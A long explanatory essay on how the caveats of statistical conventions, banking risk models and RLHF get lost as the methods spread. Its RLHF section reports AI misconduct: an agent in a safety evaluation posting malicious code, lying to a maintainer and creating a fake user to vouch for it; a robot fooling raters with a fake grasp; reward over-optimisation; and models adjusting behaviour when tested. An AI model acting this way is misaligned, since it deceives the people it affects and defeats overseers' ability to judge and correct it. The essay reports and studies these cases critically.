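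Of the 72 papers in the audit that cited Bentler and Bonett (1980), 40 did so for reasons other than the 0.90 cut-off. Of the remaining 32, 22 cited them for the claim that values above 0.90 indicate a good fit, eight used the cut-off without explicitly crediting it to them, and two accurately reported what they had said. Several of the 22 applied the cut-off to the comparative fit index, which Bentler did not introduce until 1990, so the 1980 paper could not have given a cut-off for it.

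The earliest citations of Bentler and Bonett were often accurate. Marsh, Balla and McDonald wrote in 1988 that values below 0.90 "usually mean that the model can be improved upon substantially", and warned that the values are hard to interpret. But other authors had already begun to change the wording. In 1987 Hays and colleagues kept the original reason, that models below 0.90 can often be improved, but added a rule that researchers should not accept such models. In the same year Bycio and colleagues turned the statement about values below 0.90 into one about higher values, writing that values of 0.90 or higher "reflect a reasonable model". By 1988 Vance and colleagues were citing Bentler and Bonett to support describing a fit as "good".

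Both accurate and inaccurate versions thus appeared within two years, and the inaccurate one prevailed. Lack of space cannot explain this, since one of the two accurate papers in the later sample needed only a short sentence to say that values below 0.90 usually mean the model can be improved substantially. The reversed version is more useful to authors because they normally want to show that a model is good enough to publish, and the accurate version can only show that it falls short.

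Bentler himself contributed to this when, looking back on the 1980 paper in 1992, he wrote that excellent models have values "above .90 or so". Citing the 1992 article for the cut-off would have been fair, but the audited articles cited the 1980 paper, which contains no such statement.

Bentler later helped to replace the number. Hu and Bentler (1999), in *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*, simulated models with known faults and recommended a cut-off close to 0.95 for several indices. They also recommended reporting two indices together, and warned that some of their cut-offs reject too many correct models when the sample is small. Marsh, Hau and Wen (2004), in *In search of golden rules*, disputed the reasoning behind the new values. Some of the models that Hu and Bentler had counted as faulty fitted well enough to be acceptable, and larger samples could make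 the cut-offs less likely to reject a faulty model, when a good test should become more likely to reject it. They also observed that researchers had adopted the new numbers without paying enough attention to Hu and Bentler's cautions. They found the indices more effective for comparing related models than for accepting or rejecting a single one.

### A cut-off from a telephone call

Management researchers often average the answers of a team's members to describe the team. This makes sense only if the members broadly agree, so researchers first calculate an agreement index, which James, Demaree and Wolf described in 1984. It measures how much less the answers vary than they would if people answered at random. On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. If a team's answers have a variance of 0.6, the index is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.70, which by convention is high enough to justify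 averaging.

Lance and colleagues found 79 papers that cited the 1984 article in connection with the index. Twelve explicitly credited the article with the 0.70 cut-off, which does not appear in it. The cut-off came from two other sources. One was a remark Lawrence James made to the researcher Jennifer George on 4 February 1987, apparently by telephone, which George reported in a 1990 paper. The other was a 1988 chapter in which James used 0.70 throughout the worked examples without explicitly recommending it. Lance and colleagues found no citations of that chapter.

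George defended the number by pointing out that Nunnally had given the same figure for reliability. But Nunnally had meant that figure for early research, and it does not carry over to agreement, which is different from reliability. If one judge always gives each contestant two points less than another judge does, their scores are consistent but they never agree. James had encouraged the confusion by calling the index a measure of reliability, and accepted a correction in 1993. Researchers stopped calling it that but continued to use the same cut-off.

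The twelve false attributions are some of the audit's best evidence of distance between citing authors and their source. Anyone who had read the 1984 article to find its cut-off would have discovered that it had none. But no caveat was lost in the strict sense, at least from the article that people cited, because James never published the number there and so could not have published a limit on it there.

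Researchers later applied the 0.70 cut-off to several versions of the index that behave very differently. The version for scales with many questions adjusts the result upwards for the number of questions. With ten questions and agreement of only 0.20 on each, it gives 0.71. Two later versions give 0.50 when people answer at random. Researchers also disagree about whether every team has to reach the cut-off or only the average team.

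### The rule in the software

The fourth cut-off is used in factor analysis, which helps researchers find out whether answers to many questions reflect a few underlying traits, or factors. To decide how many factors to keep, they look at each factor's eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers it accounts for, on a scale where a single question's variation counts as 1. The usual rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

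Louis Guttman proved in 1954 that there are at least as many factors as eigenvalues above 1, given the correlations in an entire population. Henry Kaiser added a second argument in 1960 for the rule of keeping one factor for each such eigenvalue. But researchers almost always have only a sample, where Guttman's guarantee fails. With 20 unrelated questions, for example, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1 in the population, but chance correlations in a sample push some above 1 and others below, so applying the rule produces factors where there are none. In a 1986 simulation comparing five methods, Zwick and Velicer reported that the rule consistently kept too many factors and never too few. A better method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size.

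As this evidence accumulated, the makers of major statistical packages set the eigenvalue rule as the default. Lance and colleagues found papers citing Kaiser in a psychology database and were able to read 22 of them. Three mentioned the rule's shortcomings, and the other 19 cited Kaiser to support using it. A review of 142 factor analyses in two management journals from the 1990s found that a quarter relied on this rule alone.

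A default spreads a practice more thoroughly than a citation does. A researcher can accept it without reading Guttman or Kaiser, or even knowing there was a choice. This cut-off was the only one of the four that Lance and colleagues told researchers outright not to use by itself.

### Small, medium and large effects

Jacob Cohen, who had drawn attention to psychologists' low statistical power in 1962, later suggested benchmarks for effect size that became as familiar as any of these cut-offs. Researchers must decide how large an effect a study should be able to detect before they can work out how many people it needs. Cohen divided the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and suggested calling a result of 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one when researchers had no better basis for choosing.

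He warned that defining these values was "an operation fraught with many dangers" and recommended them "only when no better basis for estimating the ES [effect size] index is available". In a later edition of his handbook, he added that they had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition".

Cohen also showed how badly the labels can mislead. A treatment that raises survival from 45 to 55 per cent has a correlation of 0.10 with survival, which is small on his scale for correlations, though few patients would call the effect small. He concluded that the size of an effect has to be judged in its context. He was nevertheless pleased that researchers used his values to survey published effects and combine the results of several studies, as well as to plan new ones. Using the values beyond planning therefore doesn't by itself go against his wishes, unless a result is called unimportant because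 it falls below 0.2. Lance and colleagues did not audit these benchmarks, so their figures don't measure how often later authors left out Cohen's warnings.

### Better citations and the case for conventions

Lance and colleagues endorsed 12 rules for citing sources, which Anne-Wil Harzing had published in 2002 after tracing a myth about how often employees fail in postings abroad through 60 publications. They found breaches of at least six of the rules. Three rules bear directly on the lost limits: read the original, do not misrepresent it, and do not cite a paper that merely repeats someone else's claim. Authors who followed these would have discovered Nunnally's 0.80 and the missing agreement cut-off. These three rules would have helped less with the eigenvalue cut-off, because Kaiser did recommend it. The useful rule there is to look for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

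Lance and colleagues offer no evidence that such rules change what authors do. Twelve years later, Greco and colleagues still described 0.70 as the general test of reliability.

Keeping fixed cut-offs is defensible. Cohen argued that all conventions are arbitrary and need only avoid being unreasonable. Fixed cut-offs save work, since an author with ten scales cannot defend the reliability of each from first principles, and a reviewer cannot check ten such defences. They also limit each author's discretion. Without a fixed number, someone whose scale came out at 0.62 could find reasons to argue that 0.60 was enough. The 0.70 cut-off gave people an incentive to adjust their scales, but because everyone used the same one, Hussey and colleagues could detect the resulting surplus of alphas at that value.

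These arguments do not require a single number for every purpose. Nunnally's three levels were also a convention, and they can be stated in one sentence. Their weakness is that someone has to decide which level applies, and "early research" is vague. An author with an alpha of 0.72 would have an incentive to call the study exploratory. But the author would have to make that claim in the paper, and a reviewer who knew the scale was 20 years old could object.

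## Value at risk and the Gaussian copula in banking

Banks used value at risk to estimate how much they might lose on a bad day, and the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely it was that many borrowers would default together. Specialists had described the limits of both in print before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Many of the authors who misquoted Nunnally or James had probably never opened the original, but banks cannot easily claim ignorance, because they employed specialists who understood the limits of these models and often disliked using them.

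### What value at risk leaves out

A bank's value at risk, at the 99 per cent level, is the loss it should not exceed on 99 days out of 100. If the figure is $10 million, the bank can expect to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but the figure does not show how much more.

Suppose two banks each trade for 1,000 days. Each loses more than $10 million on ten of those days and $10 million on the worst of the rest. The first bank loses $12 million on each of its ten bad days. The second loses $12 million on nine and $400 million on the tenth. Both have a 99 per cent value at risk of $10 million, but the bad days cost the first bank $120 million and the second $508 million. A trader who sells insurance against rare disasters can easily produce the second pattern, because the premiums arrive steadily and the payout falls in the worst 1 per cent of days, when value at risk does not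 measure the size of the losses.

### Modelling loans that default together

In the late 1990s, investment banks were expanding their business in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the pool, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only if a large share of the borrowers default. The safety of the highest tranche therefore depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together.

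The statistician David Li proposed a way to calculate this. As MacKenzie and Spears (2014) recount in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, Li borrowed the idea from actuaries who priced annuities for married couples and had to allow for the fact that people often die soon after their spouses. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities, such as one for each spouse or each company, into a joint probability. The Gaussian copula does this with the bell curve. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, describes the procedure:

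1. Use market prices to estimate, for each company, the probability of default by any future date.
2. Draw a random number for each company from a bell curve, with a set correlation between the numbers of any two companies.
3. Convert each number into a default date. The lower the number, the earlier the company defaults.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and record what the investor gains or loses each time.

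For a large pool of equal loans, no simulation is necessary. Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who had modelled the same problem for a single period about a decade before Li, found a formula:

probability that at most a share x of the loans default = Φ[(√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) ÷ √ρ]

Here p is each loan's probability of default, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The table applies the formula to loans that each have a 2 per cent chance of default.

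| Correlation | Under 0.5% of loans default | Over 10% default | Over 25% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.4% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 2.6% | 2.3% |

An average of 2 per cent of the loans default in every row. But an investor who loses money only after a quarter of the loans have defaulted has almost no chance of a loss at a correlation of 0.10, and more than a one in a hundred chance at 0.50.

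Even with the right correlation, the bell curve understates how often extreme outcomes occur together. Take two companies with a correlation of 0.5. If one has an outcome among its worst 5 per cent, the chance that the other does too is 24 per cent. For the worst 1 per cent it is 13 per cent, and for the worst 0.1 per cent it is 5 per cent. The chance keeps falling towards zero, so in the model the most extreme disasters are nearly unrelated. In a severe recession, however, companies tend to fail together. A copula based on the t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, avoids this problem. With four degrees of freedom, the chance levels off at about 25 per cent.

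The single correlation number that made the model notorious was mostly a later simplification. Li's paper used a separate correlation for each pair of companies, or 4,950 for a pool of 100, and assumed one common value only in a worked example. Traders later assumed that every pair had the same correlation so that they could describe a tranche with one number.

### What specialists said before the crisis

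Li wrote that the problem of combining the companies' separate default risks "has no unique solution", and described other copulas that a modeller could choose. The paper does not warn about joint extremes, so later users could not have dropped such a warning from it. Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler soon gave one in *Copulas and credit models*, published in the trade magazine *Risk* in October 2001. They warned that models of this type could expose their users to "considerable model risk". Changing the copula while keeping the same correlations could drastically alter the largest losses.

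By 2005 the warnings had reached the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*. In *How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors* (Whitehouse, 2005), Li said the most dangerous part was "when people believe everything coming out of it", and worried that very few people understood the model's essence. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, thought the market had adopted the model in a way that "overreached its appropriate use".

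Whitehouse was reporting on a trade that had gone wrong that May. In a typical version, an investor agreed to cover the first $10 million of a pool's losses in return for $3.5 million upfront and $500,000 a year. To offset the risk, the investor paid $415,000 a year for insurance on a safer tranche. According to the model, this was enough if the default risks of all the companies moved together. Then a rating agency downgraded General Motors and Ford, while the outlook for most other companies hardly changed. Within two weeks, the upfront price of insuring the riskiest tranche had risen to about $6.5 million. The investor had a paper loss of nearly $3 million, and the insurance on the safer tranche gained too little to offset it.

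Whitehouse pointed out that these investors could have adjusted the assumption, and that some of them, "wittingly or not", had ignored the option. A specialist interviewed in January 2007 for MacKenzie and Spears (2014), *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, rejected the idea that traders had believed the model. The specialist said everyone knew that the hedge worked only "if nothing else changes". MacKenzie and Spears acknowledge that this could be hindsight but find the account plausible.

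MacKenzie and Spears tried to guard against hindsight, because after a crash people have reason to claim that they had always had doubts. Their two papers draw on 114 interviews with people in the market, including 29 with quants, the mathematicians who build and run banks' models. Of the 114 interviews, 29 took place before the summer of 2007, eight of them with quants. MacKenzie and Spears relied mainly on these earlier interviews to establish what quants had thought of the model.

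Of the eight quants, five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula model, and four of them were critical. One called it "fundamentally flawed" and just "an elaborate interpolation". The fifth came closest to defending it but said that it lacked fat tails. Three of the critics had helped develop it. All five complained that they could match market prices only by using a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool, although correlation was supposed to be a property of the pool. Five people are a small sample, and the losses of 2005 may already have influenced their opinions, but the people closest to the model had almost certainly heard about its limits.

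### Why banks kept using it

At first, banks had no good alternative. Better models appeared later in the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that used a radically different one. They give three main reasons for this.

The first is pay. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and the bank's model values it at $95 million. If the bank records the $5 million profit at once, all of it counts towards this year's bonus. If the bank records a tenth each year, almost every trader will have left before the last instalment. After the energy company Enron, which had recorded such profits indiscriminately, went bankrupt in 2001, regulators and auditors wanted the inputs to these valuations to be observable. Nobody can observe a correlation directly, but from 2003 and 2004 banks traded standardised tranches with credible market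 prices, and they could run the Gaussian copula backwards to find the correlation that matched each price. Auditors accepted this as an observation, in part because the model was the market standard. The requirement was meant to prevent imaginary profits, but it gave banks another reason to keep a model that their own quants distrusted.

Risk controllers also used the standard model to judge whether a trade was properly hedged. One quant said that someone who invented a much better model would not be proved right until long after leaving the bank. The correct hedges would look wrong and might lose money for years, because everyone else would still be setting prices with the old model.

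Traders at different banks needed a common way to convert correlations into prices. Two traders might agree on a correlation of 12 per cent at the end of the day and work out the price the next morning, after the market had moved. Even small differences between their models could spoil the deal. In 2004 a team at J.P. Morgan therefore proposed that everyone use Vasicek's simple formula for the conversion. The team meant it only as a convention for quoting prices, but rival banks treated it as advice on how to hedge, for which it was plainly unsuitable, and told the market that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that the misunderstanding was deliberate. The limit on the formula's use was lost as soon as the proposal reached other banks, and the banks that dropped it gained by making the formula look worse.

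In January 2007 one quant said the copula was mainly "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss), and that without it the bank's traders would all "leave and go to competitors".

The quants knew the model's limits and discussed them with colleagues and, in part, in the trade press, so ignorance cannot explain why banks relied on it. The incentive explanation fits, although incentives did not lead the quants to hide the caveats. Bonuses, audits, hedges and prices all depended on which model other banks used, so a quant who insisted on the model's limits would have put their own bank at a disadvantage without changing the market. J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else had.

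### "The formula that killed Wall Street"

The best-known account of the copula is Salmon (2009), *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article that blamed Li's formula for helping to bring down the financial system. Salmon wrote that the formula was making people so much money that "warnings about its limitations were largely ignored".

MacKenzie and Spears agree that the copula played a part, but reject the focus on Li. The bank departments that used the full model lost perhaps a billion dollars in some cases. It takes losses of $20 billion to $50 billion to destroy a global bank, and losses on that scale came from CDOs made up of mortgage-backed securities, which were slices of pools of mortgages. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

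Investors relied on the rating agencies to assess these products, and the agencies mostly used one-period models of a kind that predated Li's paper. One group at an agency rated the mortgage securities, and another then rated the CDO using a method designed for company bonds, with few changes. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities backed by similar mortgages at 0.3, the same as for companies in the same industry, with little data to support it. The agencies estimated the chance of default from records that began in the 1990s and covered a period when house prices rose almost continuously.

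Some people who built these CDOs knowingly exploited this. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities, usually the riskiest, that would still earn the top rating for a large part of the pool. Others may not have looked. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own. The senior figure fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, having relied on a technology without building it. Among the quants, though, MacKenzie and Spears found no one who accepted the model's results unthinkingly.

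### A penalty for inaccurate models

Regulators had already tried to deal with bad models in a way that did not depend on anyone heeding a warning. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set a rule for banks that used their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, started by multiplying value at risk by three, so a bank whose ten-day value at risk was $100 million would need $300 million in capital.

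Each quarter, the bank counts its breaches, the days in the past 250 trading days when it lost more than its one-day value at risk. A correct 99 per cent model should have 2.5 breaches on average. The multiplier stays at 3 for up to four breaches. Five breaches normally raise it to 3.4 and nine to 3.85, with steps in between. Ten or more raise it to 4, and the bank in the example would then need another $100 million, even if nobody there had read about the limits of value at risk.

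The Committee admitted that the test could not reliably separate good models from bad ones. The table, based on the Committee's figures, shows the chance of each result for models that cover different shares of days.

| Days the model really covers | Expected breaches | Chance of 4 or fewer | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 22.1% |
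| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 80.5% |

A bank whose model has twice as many breaches as it should therefore avoids the penalty 44 per cent of the time. The Committee responded by creating a middle zone of five to nine breaches, in which a bank can avoid the penalty by showing that its model is sound. This caveat has survived copying, since a regulator that adopts a rule by copying its text has little reason to cut the qualifications. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, part of the Saudi central bank's rulebook, repeats both the zones and the statement that results in the middle zone could come from either accurate or inaccurate models.

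The rule had weaknesses that mattered in 2007 to 2009. The multiplier depended on the number of breaches, so the two banks described earlier, which both averaged 2.5 breaches in 250 days, would have been treated the same, although one of them lost $400 million in a day. Supervisors could consider the size of a loss, but the rule did not require a larger increase for a larger loss. The penalty also came only after the losses, and it could raise the requirement by at most a third, which was little help to a bank that had lost many times its value at risk. A model based on calm years also produces a low figure just before a crisis. The Committee had written in 1996 that no value-at-risk model would be "immune" from sudden shifts in markets, because all rely on past behaviour. It allowed supervisors, in extraordinary circumstances, to waive the automatic increase after such a shift, which is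 when the models are most likely to be wrong.

The Basel Committee later replaced value at risk in its capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off. At the 99 per cent level, expected shortfall would be $12 million for the first of the two banks and $50.8 million for the second. Its *Application guidance*, in the version effective from December 2019, describes stress tests for banks that use their own models to set capital for correlation trading portfolios.

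A columnist whose work is collected in *Risk Magazine Articles* called the change "wrongheaded and potentially dangerous", but conceded that it might do some good. Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. A supervisor can check value at risk by counting the days when losses exceed it, but a year of trading has only two or three days beyond the 99 per cent level, too few to show whether a bank has correctly estimated the average loss on those days. Backtesting has continued, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2022, applies it to individual trading desks.

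## Training language models from human feedback

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to write by predicting the next word of text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments instead. Companies now correct such behaviour largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kinds of outputs that people rated higher. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF "currently the dominant technique" for this.

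The developers of RLHF published its limits early, as specialists had done with the Gaussian copula. Several organisations that adopted RLHF have published long accounts of their own training, so readers can check whether these later texts mention those limits.

### How the training works

Ouyang and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
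2. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. The developers fitted a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gave higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

The second step treats a ranking as a set of pairs. For each pair, the reward model has a loss, which training tries to make small:

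loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

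In the third step, the language model is trained to maximise the average of

score of answer − β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer loses 2.3β points. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". They needed it because the reward model only approximates people's choices. In one of their experiments, reward models correctly predicted about 72 per cent of the choices made by the contractors whose data they were trained on. A language model trained too strongly to maximize the reward model's score could learn to give answers that score well but that people dislike.

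Neither formula has a term for who made the choice, and together they can make the model choose the majority's preferred answer more often than the raters did. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is smallest when A scores log(70/30), or 0.85 points, more than B. The optimal model for the third step gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability × e^(score/β). The table shows how often this model would choose A over B if the starting model was equally likely to write either.

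| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Developers stop training well before this ideal point, so real models are less extreme. But with a weak penalty, the views of the other 30 per cent of raters can almost vanish from the model's answers.

### What the developers warned about

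RLHF in its modern form began with simulated robots and Atari games. For the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which people made in less than an hour. Human choices worked better than the usual programmed reward on some tasks, such as the racing game *Enduro*, where people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

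Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. In the game *Q\*bert*, their program never learned to beat the first level from human choices, and they suggested that the short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, stated that the algorithm's performance was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Somebody noticed the problem, so the researchers were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

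InstructGPT was also limited by who its raters were. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project it picked them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, although the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of these people, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

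OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of its raters. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred its outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters. This result is useful, but both groups came from the same suppliers, so it provides little evidence about the preferences of people whom those suppliers would never recruit.

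InstructGPT was, in its developers' words, "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic outputs than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They also acknowledged that work on current models does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

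Ouyang and colleagues reported excessive hedging as one of InstructGPT's faults. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. They suspected that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to favor hedging.

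In 2023 Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had always expected simple versions to run into difficulties, perhaps fatal ones, because people struggle to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its failures and build something better. Critics had objected that RLHF hides problems and gives people a false sense of security. Christiano replied that developers would otherwise have used cruder fixes, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. But he rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

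### Three limits in later documents

By then other developers had taken up the method. Meta published a long report on its chat model, *Llama 2* (2023). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provided a complete open recipe for training a model after its initial phase, including the data and code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead reports tests of a finished model. Comparing selected texts like these can show what happened to a caveat in each, but it can't show how often developers drop one, as a citation audit could.

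**Raters can be fooled.** Meta's developers turned this limit into something closer to reassurance by arguing that people can usefully compare two answers even when they could not have written either, just as people who are not accomplished artists can still "appreciate and critique art". That is plausible for a poem but less so for a computer program with a mistake hidden in one line, and the developers acknowledge that their human evaluation of helpfulness included no coding or reasoning prompts. They also call human evaluation "inherently subjective and noisy", which warns that raters may be inconsistent but not that they may all make the same mistake.

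Lambert and colleagues solved the problem for some tasks by removing the human rater. In the last stage of their recipe, the model earns a reward only if its answer is verifiably correct, as an answer to a mathematics question can be. The model doesn't have to persuade anyone, but the check must be sound. The approach doesn't extend to essays or personal advice, which have no correct answer to check against.

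The closest parallel to this limit in Anthropic's recent documents is a model's awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's scoring linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The audit took place after training and used another model as judge, so it is not evidence that human raters were fooled. But it raises a similar doubt, because what an evaluator observes may differ from what the model does elsewhere.

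**Raters are few and unrepresentative.** Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, which reduces random error, but even a million choices by similar people will reflect what those people like. Meta's report repeatedly says that its safety results should be interpreted carefully because of "subjectivity of individual raters", and that the model's performance in languages other than English is fragile. It also describes RLHF as a process that "aligns towards the human preference", as if there were only one. The caveat has changed from one about whose preferences the model learned to one about noise in measuring them.

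In a further change, Tülu 3 used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to judge the answers for its preference data, at a cost of about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which calls Tülu 3 the state-of-the-art open recipe. A warning about 40 contractors no longer applies to such data, but the question of whose preferences the data reflect still does, since GPT-4o's judgements presumably reflect, indirectly, the preferences of OpenAI's own raters and researchers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* removes the judge as well. It pairs an answer from a small model with one from an even smaller model and treats the first as better, without anyone having expressed a preference about either answer.

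**The reward can be over-optimised.** Meta's developers kept this caveat and acted on it. They used a penalty like InstructGPT's, partly to prevent answers from scoring high with the reward model but low with human evaluators. They cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and used a more general reward model as a check. They had "not yet observed any such divergence" between their measure and people's preferences. Because their reward model might be biased towards their own model, they also used GPT-4 to compare Llama 2 with ChatGPT. Llama 2's lead shrank, but it still won more than 60 per cent of the time. Their report is less careful in another passage, where it states that, other things being equal, an improvement in the reward model can be "directly translated" into an improvement in the chat model.

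The limit also survives in Tülu 3, partly because of the training method. Lambert and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which applies the same pairwise loss without a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of writing it and the starting model's. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is built into this score, so a developer who had never read about over-optimisation would still apply it. Lambert and colleagues also kept some tests unseen during development to measure how far they had tuned the model to the others. They note that none of the unseen tests covered safety.

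Anthropic's summary of its test results for Mythos 5.1 does not include either of the last two limits, but it clearly revises another statement. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain.

Distance from the original paper cannot explain the changes in Llama 2 and Tülu 3, because both reports cite Ouyang and colleagues, and Meta took its basic loss function from them. Cost better explains Tülu 3's switch from human raters to GPT-4o. But Tülu 3 describes that change openly, which is different from omitting a caveat, and Meta gave reasons for trusting its raters, even if those reasons are weak.

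### Aligned with whom

Technical authors have written openly about the limits of RLHF. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about a 2023 paper by Casper and colleagues, puts the limits in its title, whereas the title of the 1980 opioid letter gave only its conclusion. The post argues that companies should disclose more about how they use RLHF, so that outsiders can hold them to account and researchers can track progress on its problems. Developers also report embarrassing behaviour in their own models. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. This resembles the flattery that people now complain of in chatbots, although Ouyang and colleagues attributed it to too few false premises in the training data, not to raters who liked being agreed with.

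The caveat is more likely to be lost in the word "aligned". A model has to be aligned with someone, and naming that person or group limits the claim. Ouyang and colleagues named the group in their introduction and discussed it at length near the end of the paper, but they left this limit out of the abstract, so it was missing there before anyone else adopted the method. The abstract mentions labellers, but not how many there were or where they lived, and concludes that the method is promising "for aligning language models with human intent". Someone who read only the abstract would not learn that these humans were mainly 40 contractors and their employers.

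Two phrases in two papers are weak evidence of how an industry uses a word. A better test would collect uses of "aligned" from product announcements, news stories and later papers, and count how often the writers specify whose intentions they mean. It would also have to allow for specialists who use the word as shorthand and know what it omits.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, that Christiano saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Field, both men see RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for getting high scores rather than for helping people.

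According to Field, Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. The maintainer was not rating answers for training, so the case is not evidence that RLHF caused the deception. It does show how much harder the evaluator's job has become since 2017, when a few white lines were enough to help evaluators judge correctly. In Toronto, Christiano also said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

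In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped the true risk was lower, because governments might slow development, but still thought it exceptionally high. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for next year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Field's article includes the three-year warning but omits the condition about speed. It also describes Christiano as formerly of OpenAI, though he had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

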